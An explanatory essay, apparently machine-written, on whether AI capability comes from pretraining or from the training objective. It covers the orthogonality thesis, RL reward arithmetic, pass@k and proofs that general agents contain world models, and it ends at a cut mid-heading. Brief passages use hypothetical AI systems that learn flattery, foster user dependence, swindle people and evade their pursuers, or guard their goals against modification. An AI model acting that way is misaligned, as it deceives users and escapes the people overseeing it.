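# Where capability comes from in machine learning: training objectives and instilled goals

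## What the question asks and how today's models are trained

A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a network to improve, such as the accuracy of its predictions or its score in a game. Developers train today's general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on several objectives in turn. In pretraining, they train the model to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, they then train it toward the behaviour they want from a product, such as answering questions, following instructions and writing code that runs. Pretraining uses most of the text a model is trained on, and researchers disagree about how much of the model's ability comes from this stage and how much from post-training.

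The disagreement centres on two claims. The pretraining claim is that general capability (the ability to do many unlike tasks, including ones outside the training) comes mainly from pretraining and depends little on whatever goal developers add later. If developers train one copy of a pretrained model to be a patient maths tutor and another to sell insurance, the two should do about equally well when given the same task. The arbitrary-objective claim is that a network trained from scratch toward an objective chosen without regard to what the network would learn from it would never become generally capable. The stock example of such an objective is the number of paperclips in existence.

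The two claims are compatible, although one seems to make the goal unimportant and the other decisive, because they concern goals introduced at different stages of training. A developer who adds a paperclip goal after pretraining adds it to a network that can already read contracts and plan a factory. If the developer instead starts with the paperclip goal, a blank network has to learn those skills from a paperclip count that stays at zero for a very long time.

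Neither claim follows from the other. Suppose that, with enough computing power and a rich enough world, a network could learn physics and commerce from a paperclip counter alone. The arbitrary-objective claim would be false, but today's models would still owe their abilities to predicting text, so the pretraining claim could still be true. Now suppose that a blank network would learn nothing from the counter, but that post-training supplies most of what makes current models good at mathematics. Then the arbitrary-objective claim holds and the pretraining claim is in doubt. Both claims differ from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. That thesis concerns which minds could exist and leaves open which of them training would produce.

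The usual description of what each training stage contributes somewhat favours the pretraining claim. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) says that pretraining supplies knowledge of language, facts about the world and basic patterns, while post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a dialogue and reason through complex problems. Complex reasoning is an ability, so even in this account post-training contributes more than a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, adds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training. But the source of the latest gains need not be the source of most of a model's ability.

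### How a network learns

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers, the weights, set how strongly each small unit of the network influences the next. At the start they are random and the output is noise. Training then repeats a short cycle. The network processes an example and produces an output, and a formula, the loss, turns that output into a single number for how wrong it was. Calculus then yields the gradient, which records for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Each weight moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

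new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Training favors internal representations of things like nouns or prime numbers only if they lower the loss. When they do, the changes that produce them tend to accumulate, even though no step in this cycle refers to nouns or prime numbers.

When a network is trained to predict text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released every stage of training. They trained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, in this way on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 8 million at a time, which took between 650,000 and 700,000 rounds of small adjustments to the weights.

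Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the correct answer with a score, called the reward. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The gradient still determines how the weights change, but it is based on far less information. Text prediction supplies a correction at every token, while RL often supplies only one number for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. One common variant grades each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If the whole group fails, the reward gives no direction for improvement.

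### The stages of a current model

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its whole training history is public. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in a dataset of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, academic papers, code and similar sources. This kind of training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer the user.

Mid-training keeps the prediction loss but changes the data. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, a mixture of the best earlier text with mathematics and coding problems, questions with answers, and instructions. A shorter stage on long documents followed. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The vagueness matters because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions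 and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mixture to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model may thus have already seen much of the behaviour that post-training will later reward. Developers also judge mid-training by the results after post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for models that carry out software tasks, compares versions by running them through the full post-training pipeline. It reports that measurements on the base model alone did not track the final results closely enough to guide decisions.

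Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the same loss for SFT as for mid-training in a small model of the preceding generation, OLMo 2, except that SFT counts it only over the assistant's words. So moving from predicting web text to answering like an assistant changes the data but not the prediction loss. Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). Much of it is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

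Post-training accounts for under 1% of the tokens used to train some recent open models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. For SmolLM3, the figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. Post-training takes up a larger share of the training time. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days to train as a base model and about 9 more for post-training. The team later continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors, and that extension alone used roughly 12% as many processor-days as the main pretraining run. These figures don't measure how much ability each stage adds, but they show that assuming post-training is a "light touch" is riskier than the token counts suggest.

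Post-training with RL usually puts a price on straying from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

where the divergence measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones and β sets the price. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Suppose a base model produces a correct proof in 2% of attempts, a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.25. The odds of a correct proof then rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the success rate climbs from 2% to about 53%. A proof that the base model would find once in a billion attempts stays hopelessly rare under the same arithmetic, hence the dispute over whether RL merely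 elicits what a base model could already do or creates capabilities that it lacked.

### Four meanings of "objective"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "objective" for several different things. Consider a model that is pretrained on text and then rewarded for correct proofs. Its loss function during pretraining is the formula for prediction error, and its data are the texts. The same formula applied only to tide tables would yield a good predictor of tides that could not prove anything, so an ability credited to "next-token prediction" may really come from the texts. The reward is the score in the later stage, such as 1 when a proof-checking program accepts the proof. The finished system's goal, if it has one, is separate from all of these. The system might aim at true theorems, at whatever the checker accepts (including errors it misses because of bugs), or at the approval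 of the person who asked.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system's reward is different from its goals. On his account, reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines led the system to recognise trash and put it away. It doesn't follow that the system comes to value the reward signal itself. Even if training selects for high-scoring behaviour, which is roughly what the algorithm is for, the resulting system's goals remain an open question.

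The pretraining claim is about the goal a model pursues and the rewards and examples used to instill it. The arbitrary-objective claim is about the loss or reward from which a model must learn everything. An experimenter who changes the pretraining text but keeps next-token prediction is testing the effect of the data, and should not attribute the result to the loss.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

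*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. The chance of success on a task always rises with capability, following the curve σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Too much or too little of a tendency, however, can lower the chance of success. In the paper's example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a system that is too cautious or not cautious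 enough can miss it, however good its arithmetic.

Test scores reflect both a model's capabilities and its goals. A model that refuses chemistry questions will score low in chemistry, however capable it is in the subject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). Anyone testing whether a new goal has changed what a model can do must therefore get the model to attempt the task in earnest before treating a low score as inability.

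### Counting attempts

Letting a model try a problem many times can show what it is able to do, beyond what it usually does. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a pass@8 of about 15%, a pass@32 of about 48% and a pass@128 above 92%. In practice, researchers draw a larger batch of n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a success. They do this because putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains.

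For a whole test, *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) averages the formula over the problems, which can hide large differences between models. Suppose two models both score 2% with one attempt per problem. If the first solves every problem 2% of the time, it reaches 48% with 32 attempts. If the second always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, it stays at 2% however many attempts it gets.

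The measure matters for RL because RL can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if the model sometimes produces one, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) states. With 32 attempts per problem, the 2% model above gives RL something to reinforce on about half the problems. A 2% start is realistic: in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a model with one billion weights that had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens and solved about 2% of a set of grade-school maths problems on a single attempt. RL raised that to about 18% in the runs that improved, though some runs at this early stage did not.

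Pass@k can be misleading when k is large. Dragoi and colleagues found that a model given 8,192 attempts per question solved every problem in a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers. Random guessing among 30 answers would succeed within a hundred tries about 97% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts, which separates reliable skill from luck. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps pass@k but recommends values of k between 2 and 32.

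### What each kind of evidence can show

An argument can expose a hidden premise or show that two claims are compatible, but it can't show how often real networks behave as it supposes. A theorem's conclusion is certain if its assumptions hold, but actual training may not meet them. Experiments with sparse rewards, which are given rarely and often only at the end of a task, come closest to testing the arbitrary-objective claim, but they usually take place in games or simulated worlds much simpler than the world described in a language model's training text.

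Experiments that alter pretraining can establish causes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons for building models under full control: the large collections of text behind ordinary models are opaque, and RL interacts with prior knowledge in complex ways. But these models tend to be small, since few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch several times. Experiments that alter post-training can start from a strong model that someone else has paid to train. They test the pretraining claim most directly, but they can't control what the model's mid-training contained. The record of frontier models covers the right scale but has no controls, because developers change the data, the model and the rewards together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that outsiders know little about how developers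 build the most advanced systems.

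## Arguments over whether any goal could train a capable system

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It often comes up in arguments about training, but it doesn't settle them. Nick Bostrom (2012) put it forward in *The Superintelligent Will* as a claim about what is possible in principle. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An AI could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom was warning against assuming that a very intelligent machine would have recognisably human motives, not describing how to build one. He adds in a footnote that a possible pairing of goal and intelligence may still be hard to bring about in practice.

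In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks the literal version is false. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, except goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. One excluded goal is to be much less efficient, and he remarks that an agent with this goal could hardly have become intelligent in the first place. This remark is about how agents become capable, and it can also be made about an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

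Armstrong comes closest to discussing training when he lists what a critic of the thesis must believe. A critic who holds that no efficient agent could have some goal G must also believe that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one to follow G, which Armstrong considers an extraordinarily strong claim. But "no pattern" covers every possible sequence of training, including one that teaches physics and commerce for years and introduces the paperclip goal only at the end. The arbitrary-objective claim is about a single pattern, in which the paperclip count is the reward from the first step, and that pattern could fail even if others succeed.

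His theoretical example, AIXI, has the same limit. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises any reward signal it is given. No computer could run it, and its computable approximations need impractical amounts of computing power. AIXI also learns about its surroundings from everything it observes, so it would keep learning even if its reward stayed at zero, whereas a network that learns only from its reward would not.

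Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any goal that isn't computationally hopeless, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or more complicated than the goal itself requires. To support this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips need not have any either.

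The people in the thought experiment already know about steel, factories and contracts, though, and they didn't learn any of it from counting paperclips. Yudkowsky's discussion of curiosity has the same gap. He argues that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't need to value science for its own sake, since it would work out that science leads to more paperclips. But instrumental reasoning can replace curiosity only in a system that can already reason, and a network with random weights can't. Yudkowsky doesn't intend the thesis to hold for "every way of constructing agents", so it need not hold for training a blank network on a paperclip count.

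The gap was easy to overlook in 2012 because people discussing the thesis usually pictured a programmer who builds a general intelligence and writes a goal into it before the program first runs. On that picture, there was no need to ask what a machine would learn from counting sand, and Bostrom could reasonably suppose that sand-counting would be an easier goal to give a machine than human values.

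### Showell's engineering question

In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Nate Showell asks whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence with a particular goal, rather than what an already intelligent machine might want. He thinks the evidence so far suggests they could not. Researchers have built systems with narrow goals since the early days of reinforcement learning, and none has become generally intelligent. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines model nothing beyond the board. Language prediction has generalised further than most objectives, but unevenly. Showell concludes that narrow training signals are probably too limited to produce general ability. He accepts that an enormous amount of computing power might change that, but his question is about what is practical.

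The first step in this argument uses "goal" in two senses. Showell asks whether a general intelligence could have a particular goal, but his evidence is about systems that learned everything from a particular objective. A developer who wanted a capable paperclip maximiser would not have to train it on paperclips alone. The evidence therefore supports at most the arbitrary-objective claim and does not answer Showell's question.

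His examples are accurate, and a chess engine in 2026 is still only a chess engine. But they are weak evidence, as Showell himself says of most such failures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that narrow signals can't yield general ability. If they can't, the next chess engine is certain to stay narrow. If they can, it will still stay narrow with a probability of perhaps 98%, because a chessboard contains no information about anything else. Seeing another narrow chess engine should then raise the probability from 50% to about 50.5%. A hundred more engines wouldn't help much, since they would all be limited to the same game. Because these systems have such tiny worlds, they reveal little about the disputed case, which is a narrow objective in a large world.

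Language prediction is harder to classify as narrow or broad. Its loss is a single number, which makes it look narrow, but its data cover much of what people have written about. If it counts as narrow, it is a large exception to Showell's pattern, but if it counts as broad, it fits his explanation well, because the objective from which the network learned most also produced the widest ability.

Showell describes language models as poor at understanding images and at acting in physical surroundings, and as jagged (strong on some tasks and weak on similar ones) even within language. The first criticism no longer holds in that form, because leading models now routinely take images as input. Their developers went beyond text prediction to achieve this, adding images to the training data and rewards for completing tasks. The improvement is therefore consistent with the view that ability follows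 the richness of the training signal. Because of these additions, the successes and failures of 2026 models are weak evidence of what text prediction alone could achieve.

A narrow objective may still be rich enough to train a capable system, because even a simple objective can set a very hard task. For example, a program might be rewarded for every dollar it tricks people out of. It could begin with clumsy pop-ups announcing a prize, which would fool a few people, and better lies would bring in more money. As victims grew wary and banks improved their defences, the program would have to learn psychology, finance and eventually whatever the people hunting it knew. This reward is as narrow as a paperclip count, but the program can start earning it early and gets more with each small gain in skill. What a network can learn from an objective depends more on these two features than on how petty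 the objective sounds.

### What interchangeable goals cost

Showell's evidence is a record of outcomes. Beren Millidge proposes a mechanism in *Orthogonality is expensive*, which concerns systems that could switch between arbitrary goals while running. An agent of this kind needs a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a separate way of scoring those results. It can then rate an action as follows:

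value of an action = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome × worth of the outcome)

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. Door A leads to the kitchen 60% of the time, to a battery charger 10% of the time, and otherwise to a dead end. Door B leads to the kitchen 50% of the time and to the charger 40% of the time. If reaching the kitchen is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, door A has a value of 0.6 and door B 0.5, so the robot takes A. If its owner then wants it to recharge, the charger is worth 1 and everything else 0. The robot looks up the same chances, gets 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, and switches to B without any new training.

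Many RL systems skip the world model and learn the values directly. Such a "model-free" robot would store two numbers, 0.6 and 0.5. These are enough to find the kitchen and take less memory and far less calculation than planning every move. But nobody can recover the charger's location from them, so the robot keeps choosing A after its goal changes. Millidge cites early deep Q-learning, in which a network learned the values of actions from reward alone, as an example of a system that keeps only information relevant to its own reward.

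A system able to take up any goal would have to store everything that might matter to some goal, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work for only one. Millidge therefore expects designers to give up some flexibility for efficiency, and real systems to fall between full generality and full specialisation. He doesn't claim to know how much efficiency highly capable systems lose by being flexible, although his conclusion about the future depends on it. A small loss would favour a few general systems, while a large one would favour a great many specialised systems.

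Readers objected that this isn't what the orthogonality thesis denies. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Orthogonality is expensive* locates the trouble in the order of the quantifiers, the words "for any" and "there exists". Written out, the claims are easy to tell apart:

- For any goal, there exists a possible agent that pursues it. (the orthogonality thesis)
- There exists an agent that can take up any goal. (the flexibility that Millidge calls expensive)
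- For any goal, training a blank network on that goal produces a capable agent. (what the arbitrary-objective claim denies)

Millidge accepted the objection and moved his disclaimer from a footnote into the main text. The objection does not weaken the case for the mechanism, which applies directly to training. If a model-free learner keeps only what helps it earn reward, then training it on a trivial reward will give it only trivial knowledge, which will be of little use if its goal later changes.

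### Predictors that can play any part

Training a network to predict text addresses Millidge's concern about resources, because it rewards keeping knowledge that no single goal would justify. A fact about batteries doesn't help the network continue a love letter, but it lowers the loss on a repair manual, and the training data contain both.

The simulator view of language models holds that a pretrained network imitates whatever process produced its text. Given the opening of a con man's letter, it continues as a con man would, and given a doctor's notes, it continues as a doctor would. Training never scored the network on what its words brought about in the world, so on this view there is no reason to expect it to share the con man's interest in money, which belongs to the character. The view includes a version of the orthogonality thesis for predictors, in which a model trained only to predict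 can imitate agents with any goal and any degree of skill up to its own limit. Accurate prediction doesn't favour clever characters over foolish ones, since a good predictor has to reproduce their blunders correctly. Much text also involves no goal at all, and a network can learn something about the world from predicting the year in a timestamp without acquiring a goal.

This is a good argument for the pretraining claim, because a prompt can change the goal while every weight stays the same. But "any goal" is probably too broad. A reader's comment under *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests the narrower claim that pretrained models are good at pursuing goals that are plausible given their training data, which are roughly the goals people might have. The same reader thinks this holds best before outcome-based RL, and guesses that some of the flexibility survives it. The simulator view also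 starts from a network trained to predict a huge and varied body of text, so it doesn't show what the same network would have learned if it had been trained on a paperclip reward instead.

### Whether general ability lowers almost any loss

A bolder argument holds that the choice of objective hardly matters for capability. Almost every task depends on the same physics and logic, so almost any training that exposes a network to some part of reality rewards greater understanding. If an engineer accidentally trains a weather model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model will forecast poorly, but it will still have learned a great deal. Even a model that learns to cheat can become more capable, since fooling a well-made proof checker takes skill.

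According to this argument, good goals get no such help. Nothing in physics defines kindness, so a reward meant to teach it has to match human wishes precisely, and a reward for answers that people like may teach flattery. Mistakes in knowledge also tend to be easier to discover than mistakes in values. If a model has learned the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2, its bridge simulation will fail, and it can trace the error. But a model that has learned the goal of making users dependent on it will run into no comparable failure, and judged by that goal, there is nothing to fix.

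If the first half of this argument is right, it seriously undermines the arbitrary-objective claim, because a great many objectives would work. But training on an encyclopedia gives the network a correction at every word, and a model that can debug a bridge simulation is already very capable. A paperclip reward provides neither frequent corrections nor a capable starting model. If making the first paperclip takes 20 steps in a row and the learner gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Raising its accuracy to 60% per step makes success 38 times more likely, yet in a thousand attempts it will still most likely make no paperclip, and so receive no sign that greater general ability raised its expected reward. The argument therefore works only for objectives where small gains in ability visibly increase the reward, such as the swindler's dollars.

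### Adding the goal afterwards

A developer can also avoid the problem by teaching the network first and giving it the goal later. Armstrong described a version of this before language models made it look practical. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, connected to a human-level AI with goal G. The second AI asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to and chooses the one that best serves G. Together they act as a superintelligence with goal G, although none of the Oracle's ability came from pursuing G. Armstrong argues that to rule this out, a critic would have to believe that only systems with certain goals can predict well, and that they lose this skill when their goals change.

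This is a convincing answer to Showell's question as he phrased it. If a general intelligence is achievable at all, one with a petty goal looks achievable too, as long as the system doesn't have to learn its capabilities by training on that goal. The answer offers no support for training from scratch on the petty goal, and it supports the arbitrary-objective claim in one respect, since all the difficult learning happens before the goal is introduced.

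Armstrong's Oracle arrangement keeps the knowledge and the goal in separate systems, whereas today's post-training adjusts the same weights that hold the knowledge. A long run of RL toward one reward could start to produce the specialist that Millidge describes.

Some goals may also be harder to install than others. Armstrong grants that whatever process eventually produces a superintelligence might be unable to give it certain goals. Yudkowsky, who warns that he may be misquoting him, says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave some weight to the possibility that only certain goals could remain stable in powerful systems of realistic size. This might happen, for instance, because retraining can properly supervise only goals about what the system directly senses. It would then be easier to train a system to care about a count shown on a camera feed than about paperclips it will never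 see.

### Whether a petty goal would last

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, extends the dispute to what happens after training. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a system kind, but it disputes which goals persist once capable agents improve themselves and compete. It argues that goals depend on concepts, and that concepts change as understanding grows. A system whose physics has moved far beyond everyday objects must keep working out what still counts as a paperclip, and must resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Rivals that value intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake don't have to do either. Over a long competition they should win, so the essay predicts a drift toward the pursuit of intelligence itself. As evidence it cites human history, in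 which evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and some of them now map the radiation left over from the early universe.

Critics answered that the thesis, even in its strong form, concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, not competition, and that it is compatible with some goals arising more often than others. Another objection is that a single agent might win early and end the competition while its goal was still intact. The essay calls this the best argument against its position and replies that holding on to that much power would require ever more intelligence. One reader doubted that intelligence wins at all, noting that ants do very well and suggesting that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few clever ones.

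The argument depends mostly on the burden of keeping a petty goal, but the essay never estimates how large that burden is. A system that had mastered the physics of stars might need only a tiny fraction of its effort to keep track of bent wire. It would also have good reason to do science and gather resources in the meantime, just as its rivals would. The human example is stronger evidence that goals change as minds develop than that they all change in one direction. Even if the essay is right, it describes agents that are already capable and doesn't explain how they became so.

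### Where the predictions differ

Showell's account implies that, on any realistic budget, an untrained network rewarded only for one remote quantity will stay as narrow in a rich world as it would on a chessboard. If general ability lowers almost any loss, such a network should pick up skills that nobody rewarded. A paperclip learner that taught itself to negotiate would be strong evidence against Showell's account. Repeated failures under sparse reward would support it, especially if learning began once developers added intermediate rewards or pretrained the network.

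The same two views disagree about pretraining data. If a system can learn general ability from almost any data about the real world, as one view holds, developers should be able to swap one large dataset for another and lose little. The other view holds that ability depends on how rich the training signal is, so the choice of dataset should matter a lot.

Millidge's mechanism implies that a system trained from scratch on one reward will perform poorly when the reward changes, and that the more closely its training fitted the first task, the less of what it learned will be reusable. Mathematicians have since tried to settle by proof whether competence across many goals requires a world model.

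The selection-pressure essay lists observations that would count against its argument. They include models that keep to their literal training targets while their concepts change radically, self-modifying systems that protect an arbitrary inherited goal, and agents with rigid, narrow aims that routinely beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

People who propose adding the goal after pretraining must expect copies of one pretrained model to stay about equally capable even when developers give them opposite aims. Of the predictions in this debate, this is the easiest to test on existing models.

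## What has been proved about goals and world models

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture, so it also covers model-free systems. Millidge argues that these systems keep only the knowledge their own reward requires. That is compatible with the proof, because an agent that has to succeed at enough different goals can't discard much of what it learns about its environment.

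### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state has a fixed probability, written P, of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here means a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

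A sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals may also contain alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. Finding the engineer is the better choice if the repair is difficult.

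The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. Its failure rate relative to the best possible agent can be at most δ for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time, and an investigator who doesn't know this wants to find out by watching the agent. The investigator gives the agent a goal that requires pressing either a red or a blue button and then pulling the lever ten times. The agent succeeds if it pressed red and the gate opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the gate opens more than k times.

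When k is 2, blue wins 62% of the time and red 38%, so a perfect agent presses blue. When k is 3, red wins 65% of the time, so the agent presses red. The investigator raises k from zero, sees the agent switch to red at 3 out of 10, and estimates the probability at 0.3. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

An imperfect agent might switch in the wrong place. With a δ of 0.1, the agent in this example still has to switch at 3, because a 38% chance is less than nine-tenths of a 62% chance. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pulls of the lever narrow this range but make the goal longer. Each pull adds two sub-goals (pulling the lever and getting the right result), and the button adds one, so N pulls require a depth of 2N + 1.

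Theorem 1 limits the error in each estimate:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the upper bound on the error at a depth of 2 is about 0.75. This is too loose to be informative, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the right answer. At a depth of 101, which allows 50 pulls of the lever, the error is at most about 0.075. Longer goals can also make up for frequent failure. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one gives the same accuracy at a depth of 901.

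The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the bound allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points at a depth of 101, so the agent could be treating the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had already built world models from random exploration and used them to plan. The experiment shows that an investigator can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether training on goals would have produced one.

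### Agents that look one step ahead

In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, its behavior gives no information about the size of any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose two levers each open a gate with the same probability, and the agent's goal is for the gate to be open at the next step. Pulling either lever is optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. The agent may still contain a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

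This need not count against learning from text prediction, even though the loss at each position depends only on the next token. A text predictor has to give probabilities, whereas the agent in Theorem 2 only has to pick an action. If a gate opens in 30% of the stories that begin a certain way, forecasting 30% gives an average loss of 0.61, and forecasting 50% gives 0.69. Accurate probabilities therefore lower the loss even one step ahead, although they are probabilities of text and not directly of what an action would cause.

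### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some conditions. If the agent can act at random, δ must be below 0.5. Otherwise it could choose between the red and blue buttons by coin toss every time, succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For the same transition and depth of 101, the permitted error rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12.

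When the agent can't see the whole state, the result still holds if the goals refer to the environment's true states. It holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals in the proof have no time limit, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever as many times as it needs to. The agent only has to reason about its first choice of button. Cifuentes notes that penalising slowness might make the result false, and that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because a blind agent could then be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

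Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't act at random. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as the gate opening three times in a row or staying shut five times in a row.

A further assumption, that the agent does well on every goal, is unrealistic for trained systems. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and still recovers an approximate model. Under this weaker assumption, however, using longer goals no longer removes all the uncertainty. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 10% on average, the bound on the average error stays at or above 0.1 however long the goals are.

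### What one goal demands

These results suggest that two agents already competent at many long goals would have to contain much the same model of a shared environment, even if they were trained on different sets of goals, provided that each set was rich enough. A planner could then use that model for a new goal without further training, as in the example of the robot choosing between two doors. This fits the pretraining claim, since it would explain how a tutor and an insurance seller could draw on the same knowledge. But Theorem 1 doesn't show that a model came from pretraining, that the agent uses it to plan, or that post-training would leave it intact.

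The results are much less useful to someone who wants to train a network on one goal. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals, but that subset can still be large. According to Nayebi, its size is proportional to the goal depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, testing 50 values of k for every possible transition would take 100,000 goals. An agent with a single fixed goal covers only one of these, and its behavior shows at most that a probability is probably above or below some threshold.

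Cifuentes gives an example of how little a single goal can require. An agent can move left or right along a row of five positions, though a move sometimes fails. Moving outward from either end returns it to the middle. Its goal is to reach an end and then return to the middle on the next step. If left is at least as reliable as right, the best policy is to choose left every time. The agent can follow this policy out of habit, without knowing how reliable either move is.

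One could argue that Theorem 1 should apply to a paperclip maximiser after all, because competence at a harder goal includes competence at many others. An agent that wants to make a billion paperclips needs wire, electricity, money and permits, and each of these brings sub-goals of its own. Getting permits might mean understanding officials, and raising money might mean understanding investors.

Theorem 1 requires an agent to succeed at any goal an investigator gives it, but a paperclip maker needs to achieve only the sub-goals in its own plan. If one supplier always delivers, the paperclip maker doesn't need to know how the others operate. Even a long plan doesn't necessarily require broad knowledge. In a perfectly predictable factory, an agent could follow a fixed routine of a thousand steps without knowing what would happen if it did anything else. A hard goal requires broad knowledge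 mainly when the agent can't tell in advance which sub-goals it will need.

### One goal in a changing world

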